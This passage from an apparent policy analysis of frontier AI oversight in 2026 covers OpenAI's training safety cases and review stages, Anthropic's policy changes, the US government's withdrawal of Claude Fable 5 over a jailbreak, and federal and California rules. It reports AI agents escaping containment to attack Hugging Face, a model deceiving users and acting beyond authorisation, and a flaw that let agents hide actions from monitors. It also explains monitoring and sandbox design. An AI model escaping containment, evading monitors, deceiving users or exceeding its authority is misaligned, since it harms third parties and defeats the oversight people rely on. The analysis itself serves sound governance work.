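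The standard depends on how capable the model is. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, so it needs safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes, so it needs safeguards during development as well. In both cases the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and SAG and OpenAI's leadership judge what counts as sufficient.

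These thresholds apply to biological and chemical capabilities, hacking, and AI self-improvement. In 2025, OpenAI put sandbagging and undermining safeguards on a separate list of research topics because they did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. Its rules were therefore more developed for models that could help criminals than for models that misbehaved inside OpenAI's laboratory.

By July 2026, the safety staff had also lost some organisational independence. OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, in a reorganisation meant to bring safety and research together, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, resigned afterwards. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety harder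 to coordinate. Safety staff may now hear about a training run earlier and have more influence over it, but the executive who settles disputes between research and safety is now responsible for both.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) escaped their containment during a test of hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's August technical report. METR investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

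OpenAI had also run into problems with a model trained for long tasks, which a few employees were using. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

OpenAI responded much more broadly to the Hugging Face attack. It halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, then cleared the workloads one at a time. It acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the replacement monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the small unit of text a model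 produces at each step) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. A likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a call to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

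In the same post, OpenAI conceded that it needed to go beyond the current Preparedness Framework. Six weeks later it published its guidelines on safety cases for training.

### What a training safety case should show

The guidelines of 28 September have three technical pillars, which The Indian Express lists as alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI presents them as practices. Rewritten as claims, they come to roughly this:

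- Top claim: the training run can continue without the model causing serious harm.
  - Claim 1, alignment training: the run does not teach the model to misbehave. Evidence: automated and manual checks of the training data, grading that penalises cheating, and measurements of how often the model recognises a test, with a level that blocks the run.
  - Claim 2, containment: a model that misbehaves anyway cannot leave its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it works. Evidence: attempts to break out by intermediate versions of the model, after a safety analysis of those attempts.
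  - Claim 3, monitoring: if the model tries something dangerous, staff will find out and stop it in time. Evidence: live monitoring that misses very little, alerts to a person on call, an automatic pause, and records that nobody can alter afterwards.

OpenAI says automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning. This practice, which falls under the first claim, also protects the third because it would avoid the kind of training pressure that METR's questions revealed at Anthropic.

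OpenAI calls its approach defence in depth, and the strength of this argument depends on whether the layers can fail together. If each of the three layers fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But a model that recognises tests might behave well in the alignment measurements and also be able to evade the monitors. If monitoring fails whenever alignment training does, and the third layer still fails independently, the chance of total failure is one in 100. These numbers are illustrative, but a reviewer would need to ask about this dependence before accepting that three moderately good layers provide very good protection together.

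Under the guidelines, several senior leaders should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. These leaders include the research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The executives in charge of the run should be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should reflect this. Feakins and colleagues had complained that writers on AI safety cases rarely name a risk owner, but OpenAI does name one. However, if the July reporting lines still apply, the head of safety reports to the vice president of research and safety, so a manager and her subordinate may hold two of the vetoes.

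Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks full implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of where developers are today but still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it or the model gave up. Counting failed attempts matters because a safety case that records only successful escapes leaves out most of the warnings.

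The larger gap is that a developer could follow every item without explaining why the remaining risk is low enough, or who decided what counts as low enough. OpenAI largely admits this when it describes full safety cases as an aspiration. It says rigorous safety cases are harder to write for AI than for aviation or nuclear power because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning (RL) runs. They do not cover deployment, whether internal or external, or pretraining, the earlier and usually longer phase in which a model learns to predict text.

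### Reviews at three stages

OpenAI covered deployment in a separate post on 18 November. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's development into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The boundaries between stages are therefore hold points, although OpenAI, which is also the applicant, controls them.

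During research, OpenAI relies most on sandboxes and monitoring, because it cannot yet count on the model to behave safely. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the sandboxes. A "control room" can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In internal deployment, employees can give the model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages and code, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment and system-level controls.

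At each stage, reviewers ask whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI says these decisions "may be reviewed" with SAG and overseen by the SSC, so it is unclear which ones reach either body. In its August post, OpenAI did not say who ordered the pauses, and it has not reported any case of the SSC overruling the executives.

Laws add little to OpenAI's own review at the training stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with California and EU law in mind, covers models the company has released. It also covers some internal models, but only for the risk that they circumvent oversight.

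### The record of refusals

OpenAI's decisions since July, as far as it has made them public, are these:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Reason it gave | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Internal access to a model trained for long tasks | Failures that its tests had missed | Limited access resumed |
| July to August | RL training of the latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks | The Hugging Face incident and signs that Astra might be Critical in hacking | The pause was over by 18 August |
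| Until 28 August | Its largest planned frontier RL run | Need for more evidence of alignment and working safeguards | The run went ahead |
| 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training gained limited internet access | Training resumed on 1 October |
| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and actions beyond what users had authorised | OpenAI planned further training from the same base model |

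OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* gives the date on which the largest run went ahead. Other work on Astra also stopped in August. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that the model might have reached the Critical level in hacking, and on 18 August many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September.

The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems. The agents found unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed those flaws before it restarted training. It said it found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. This is useful evidence for the decision to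 resume, but OpenAI produced and judged it itself, and announced the result three weeks after training restarted.

GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models whose training OpenAI had paused. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

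### What a costly refusal proves

David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee who helped draft the Preparedness Framework, argues that the company rushes from one launch to the next without taking enough care. According to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, a spokesperson replied that OpenAI pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The exchange reflects the main dispute about self-review, in which critics say that a company cannot be trusted to judge its own safety case, and OpenAI points to times it decided not to proceed even though that hurt the company.

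The reply is partly convincing. OpenAI said in August that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. If its reviews were only for show, it would have had little reason to hold back its largest planned run, which had no dissatisfied customers and no public launch that could embarrass the company. Internal reviewers can also act within hours on information that an outside regulator might not see for weeks.

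GPT-6.1 Astra is the most visible refusal but weaker evidence, because a model that misleads its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product, and Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. A harder test would be a model that customers badly wanted and that endangered only third parties.

The pauses also came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI has not published an example of a training safety case that led reviewers to refuse a run before an incident. This is not yet a strong objection because the guidelines are only a few months old.

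A more basic problem is that refusals cannot show where a company has set its limit. In the earlier example, where the loss L was 999 times the benefit B, society's limit was a 0.1% chance of harm, while a developer that bore a hundredth of the loss would accept about 9%. Now suppose that lawsuits and public anger after an incident raise its share of the loss to a tenth. Its limit falls to

B / (B + 99.9B) ≈ 1%,

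so it becomes much more cautious and starts turning down profitable models. It would still accept ten times as much risk as society should. The worrying models are those with a risk between 0.1% and 1%, and in the public record these would appear as approvals. To judge the reviewers, an outsider would need to see the cases they approved and the reasons they gave.

OpenAI also accepts that self-restraint has limits in a competitive market. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Grande (2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have both cited their companies' pauses in calling for tighter rules.

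### Anthropic's pause pledge

A company can change the rules it writes for itself, as Anthropic did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but version 3, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

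The change makes some sense on Anthropic's assumptions. If a less careful rival would reach the same capability a month later, a pause by one company would do little to protect the world. But the same reasoning lets each leading company wait for the others to act first, and a promise that lapses under competition is weakest when safety measures would set a company back the most.

The policy relies on published roadmaps and risk reports instead of the pledge. It requires outside review of a risk report only in certain circumstances, and Anthropic still makes the decision after the review. METR's reviews, for instance, came after the models were on the market. Under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic escalated high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. OpenAI's equivalent is escalation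 from SAG to the leadership and the SSC.

After dropping the pledge, Anthropic still delayed the pretraining of new frontier models, a stage that OpenAI's guidelines do not cover. The delay lasted six weeks, and Anthropic said it had decided on it independently of any safety incident, according to InfoCom. This is a counterexample to the idea that developers stop only after an accident.

### Evaluators inside the company

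On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators with employee-like access, and Altman promised to do the same. OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI gave them code, documents and access to some technical staff, but staff accompanied them on site and their devices stayed on the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

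The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive details, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

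On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors:

- Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, choosing its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and will see some safety case documents.
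- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Critics found it much narrower than what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack and that only two assessors seemed free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects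 to deepen the relationships.

The publication terms are better than those of the summer pilot, at least for Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. Mowshowitz reports these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That is probably the most valuable thing an outsider could check at a company that reviews itself. A proposed second assessment by Transluce, in early 2027, would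 at least include information on how test results affect release decisions.

Access also depends on whether employees feel safe talking. In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, said the company told him he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR. The three wrote to the SSC that OpenAI could not ensure AI safety on its own.

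OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. It said an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. Either way, employees now have a reason to hesitate before telling an assessor something awkward.

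### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Embedded evaluators give outsiders better access to information but leave the decision with the company. A standards body could take over part of that decision. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the laboratories would fund it, and independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

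Amodei preferred a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models, similar to the aviation regulator. Even so, OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, Stan reported that the companies planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) (*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). They hope to form it by early 2027.

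If SAFA follows Hassabis's design, a board with an outside majority would make it more independent of any one developer than SAG is, but the industry would still fund it. Developers could ignore a bad result during the voluntary phase. Tests in the month before release would also come too late for the problems OpenAI had in July and September, when models caused trouble during testing and training.

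Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed shared standards that would apply earlier. Before a model crossed each set level of capability, its developer would have to show that the safeguards were adequate. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model does.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, or how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Altman and Brockman left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

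## Federal review of new models in the United States

In June 2026, the US government used export controls to force an Anthropic frontier model off the market, and OpenAI delayed the full release of one of its own at the government's request. Congress has never passed a law for licensing AI models, and both actions came within a month of an executive order in which the government promised voluntary review.

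### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws. The text, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model".
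2. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spying agency, makes the determination after consulting other officials.
4. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

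Developers take part voluntarily. A final clause provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

An earlier draft asked for up to 90 days. Industry representatives objected that this would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. EDUCAUSE describes both periods as time before public release, but the signed text counts the 30 days back from release to trusted partners, so a public launch could come well after the 30 days end.

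The order leaves out much of what a safety case review would need. The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model would not be covered just because it made biological weapons easier to build. More importantly, the order sets no test that a covered model must pass before release. Officials find out how capable the model is, but the developer does not have to argue that its safeguards are good enough for that capability.

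The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), decides which models the review covers, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The NSA has the expertise and doesn't depend on developers for money. However, it hacks foreign targets, so it may want the capabilities it is assessing. Outsiders also cannot check a classified test.

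The civilian alternative is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test their models before deployment since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The order gives Commerce only a consulting role in the new process, but Commerce was the department that acted ten days later.

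### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Dario Amodei a letter placing both under export controls, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

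The directive barred all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees, from using the models. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The directive was based on export control powers, not on the June executive order. The law firm Steptoe explains that once a model is under export control, supplying it to a foreign national abroad is an export that needs a federal licence. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, describes the directive as the first known use of export control powers of this kind. The order's clause against mandatory licensing did not prevent the directive, because the clause limits only what its own section authorises. Another section preserves departments' existing legal powers.

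Export controls are an odd tool for deciding whether a model is safe to release. Legally, American citizens could have kept using Fable 5, and a company that checked passports might have continued to serve them. The controls worked as a recall because a company running a mass-market service doesn't know its users' citizenship. They would do much less to stop a developer's American staff from training or using a dangerous model internally.

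### The evidence against Fable 5

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Before launch, Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and the US government itself.

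Anthropic later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, reported that the jailbreak gave access to Mythos 5 and that the White House worried about China getting the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same model, so the important question is whether the technique unlocked abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to withhold.

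In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller and older model. If that is right, the Amazon report showed a gap in the safeguards but very little additional danger. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result.

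More broadly, the company objected that no developer could meet the standard the government seemed to be applying. If 500 people independently look for a narrow jailbreak and each has a 1% chance of finding one, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would keep almost every model off the market. A workable standard has to consider what the jailbreak lets someone do.

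### How Anthropic got the controls lifted

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also causes Fable 5 to refuse more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

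The 99% figure concerns single attempts with one known technique. If 1% of attempts succeeded and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and it also looks for patterns of misuse. Even so, the more useful number for a reviewer is how often a persistent attacker gets something harmful.

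The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". His letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), cited significant progress in addressing the risks. On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day after almost three weeks. It had been available for three days before the directive.

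Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic lists four:

- Government evaluators will get early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
- Anthropic will tell the government about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share new safeguards for testing.
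- Anthropic will set aside staff and computing power for joint research and government testing.
- Anthropic will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for the industry.

The company describes these as a mix of existing work and its own proposals, so it is unclear which of them, if any, the government demanded. They would give evaluators much better access to information. But a government team that tests models on the developer's computers, alongside the developer's engineers, is less independent than readers might assume from its public funding.

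Stop orders usually put the burden of proof on the government. In this case, Anthropic had to satisfy officials before it could resume sales, even though the officials had not published their evidence or a standard.

Anthropic has since begun drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They propose to score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. The proposal would help officials and companies compare jailbreaks, but the published outline does not set a score at which the government should withdraw a model.

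### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models openly on 26 June, but instead offered them to a small group of partners. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), named after the flagship of the series, OpenAI says it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and that it was limiting the launch at the government's request.

OpenAI does not mention an export control or other formal order in its account. The request followed concerns at the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). TechSpot, citing The Information, also reports that the administration would approve customers case by case, but OpenAI says only that it had told the government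 which partners were taking part.

OpenAI reported that the flagship model could find bugs and some building blocks of an attack in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but had not produced a complete working attack by itself under test conditions. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for jailbreaks that would work across many kinds of request. Neither OpenAI nor the government has explained which evidence persuaded officials, or what result would have led them to refuse.

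The administration cleared the models for a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, according to Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. OpenAI had cooperated because it thought doing so was the quickest way to a wider release, but it objected to making such a process the long-term default.

The government did not hold back every model. While the public was waiting for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, which it described as a cheaper and faster version of Opus 4.8. Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts the releases in *The Once And Future Fable #5* and calls the new arrangement an "ad hoc licensing regime". The threshold for holding back a model seems to have been around the capability of Mythos, but companies had to infer this from what officials did.

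### A framework the public cannot read

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and decided not to publish it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it prevented American developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could affect the UK institute that had helped to test Fable 5.

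GPT-6 Astra came out after the framework was finished, but the public still has no rules by which to judge how the government handled Astra or any later model. Keeping the benchmark questions classified is clearly justified, because developers could train models on them and attackers could learn from them. But publishing the deadlines, the kinds of evidence required and a route of appeal would reveal much less.

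### Whether this amounts to licensing

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, had predicted that the order would create an involuntary approval system. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, which he says does not represent OpenAI's views, he argues that the June restrictions proved him right. His main complaint is that nobody, including the officials responsible, knew what a company had to do to get approval. He expected officials to refuse every request for a general release if they had no standard they were comfortable with.

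That last prediction was too strong, since officials cleared both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 before the framework was finished. But the approvals support his complaint in another way, because the companies did not learn what criteria officials had used.

Ball also doubted that the government had the staff to write a good standard. By his account, officials fired a new head of CAISI within days of the hire, and much of the center's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for part of the crisis over Mythos. CAISI was still able to test Fable 5's safeguards in June.

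Conner, whose think tank leans left, focuses on the threat behind the government's requests. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and could expect similar treatment if it refused. In his view, the government now decides what standards the best models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them, without explicit authority from Congress. He accepts, though, that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

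In response, the administration points to the order's voluntary wording and the need to protect national security. When the order came out, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called it a "common-sense approach" of working with industry to balance innovation and security, in a statement quoted by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. A Commerce spokesman later defended the two weeks of talks with Anthropic in similar terms. But Lutnick's wording when the controls ended fits awkwardly with a voluntary scheme. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

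Under the executive order, a developer can go ahead if the government does nothing. But once Commerce had imposed the controls, Fable 5 stayed offline until officials agreed to its return, so Anthropic needed permission in practice. OpenAI probably had the legal right to release GPT-5.6 without the government's approval, but it would have risked a similar directive. Ball and Conner are therefore right about how the most capable models were treated in June, although two cases do not establish that every later model needs approval.

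A permanent system would have a weaker legal basis. An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully require permits unless an existing or new law authorized them, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Export law gave Commerce a basis for restricting foreigners' access, which is narrower than a general power to decide what Americans may release. In the June episode, Anthropic complied and negotiated, so no court ruled on how far Commerce's power extends.

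### Arguments for and against a government gate

Requiring government approval before release takes the decision away from a company that would bear little of the harm. Officials also have intelligence about attackers that no company has, and they can compare models from competing developers. If they hold every company to the same standard, a careful developer loses less by waiting. Giving defenders early access can reduce the harm directly, because a hospital or power company can fix a flaw before attackers get a model that finds it.

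These benefits depend on how well the government reviews models. In June, officials recalled one model for behaviour that, if Anthropic's tests were right, other models already on sale could reproduce. Review of that kind would not put competitors on an equal footing and would do very little to protect the public.

Delaying a release can also hurt developers financially. Ball argues that they recover much of the expense of training in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. If a model has six months at the frontier, a 30-day delay could use up about a sixth of that time. The delay would matter less if the review overlapped with the company's own tests, or if competitors had to wait as well. Ball also worries about data centers, because companies are building them on the assumption that they can sell AI services worldwide rather than only to a hundred approved firms.

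He also argues that developers learn how safeguards fail by watching large numbers of people use a model, which they can't do if the model is kept from the public. A better-run review would not solve this problem. METR's March review of Claude Opus 4.6 supports him to some extent, since METR relied partly on several weeks of uneventful public use. A limited release can supply some of the same evidence, but a few selected companies will not try everything that millions of users would.

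Ball thinks bad outcomes are more likely if only powerful organisations, including the government itself, can use the best models. Conner says secrecy would allow officials to treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and refuse the Democratic National Committee, though he does not claim that this has happened. The James Madison Institute argues more generally that a well-intended choke point will become a political tool for whoever holds power next.

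The institute would prefer developers to share significantly more capable models with CAISI a few weeks before release, with no new legal powers. This is close to what the executive order described. One problem with a voluntary arrangement is that the reviewer cannot stop a developer that ignores a bad result. Another is that a government with other powers over the developer can make a request nearly compulsory.

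American constitutional law may also limit the design of an approval requirement. If courts treat a model's code or output as protected speech, a licensing law would need clear standards, quick decisions and access to judges, and the government would have to justify a refusal. These protections would also address much of Ball and Conner's criticism of the current system. They would not remove the burden of waiting for a decision, and they could be hard to reconcile with the use of classified evidence.

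Mowshowitz argues that American models need more regulation than Chinese ones because they are more capable. He therefore rejects the simple comparison in which the United States hurts itself by restricting its best models more than China restricts its own. This is a reason to set the threshold high and keep moving it as technology changes, but it doesn't establish where the threshold should be.

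### Bills that would make review mandatory

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would put the Department of Energy in charge of reviewing new models. As introduced, the bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part in the department's testing programme and hand over material such as code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who deployed a covered system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

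The bill would require evaluation without setting a safety score that a model must reach. The department could therefore keep a developer off the market for refusing to cooperate, but not simply because its model did badly in the tests. The department would use what it learned to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

A computing threshold lets a developer know before training whether the law will apply. But it is a poor measure of danger, because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same computation. A separate proposal, Representative Nate Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, defines covered models by capability, which is a better measure of danger. As with the NSA's benchmark, though, someone has to test a model to find out whether it is covered.

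The revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would also add mandatory review. Conner describes the FRONTIER Act and a separate AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of the problems he raises. He wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. While protesting the June directive, Anthropic also supported a power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process.

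### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

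The accord had few practical deadlines until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates they set:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including checks that models do not access systems in unexpected ways |
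| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The second commitment covers models that go beyond their instructions during training or internal use, a danger that the NSA's cyber benchmark could miss. In this respect, the accord applies earlier in development than the June order does. But an auditor may start work a month before the company has settled the minimum standards to audit against. The companies also hire their own auditors, and the board committees are part of the companies they oversee.

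## California's plan for licensed private reviewers

California has passed three laws on the oversight of frontier AI, but none of them requires a developer to submit a safety case or wait for anyone's approval. In November 2026, experts advising Governor Gavin Newsom proposed going much further, with compulsory testing by state-licensed private reviewers. The state would then not have to employ all the expertise itself. But a developer normally chooses and pays its private reviewer, so it may be able to find a lenient one.

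### The laws already passed

In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside safety audits of the largest developers. A year later he signed a compromise, SB 53, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as "a requirement for transparency rather than regulatory control". Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to the signing announcement by the Governor of California (2025).

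A framework covers a company's general approach, so a developer can comply without arguing that a particular model is safe. The incident reports are also incomplete. According to CalMatters, developers only have to file one when someone dies or is injured, or a catastrophic risk materialises. The attack on Hugging Face probably didn't qualify, although a reviewer would want to know about it.

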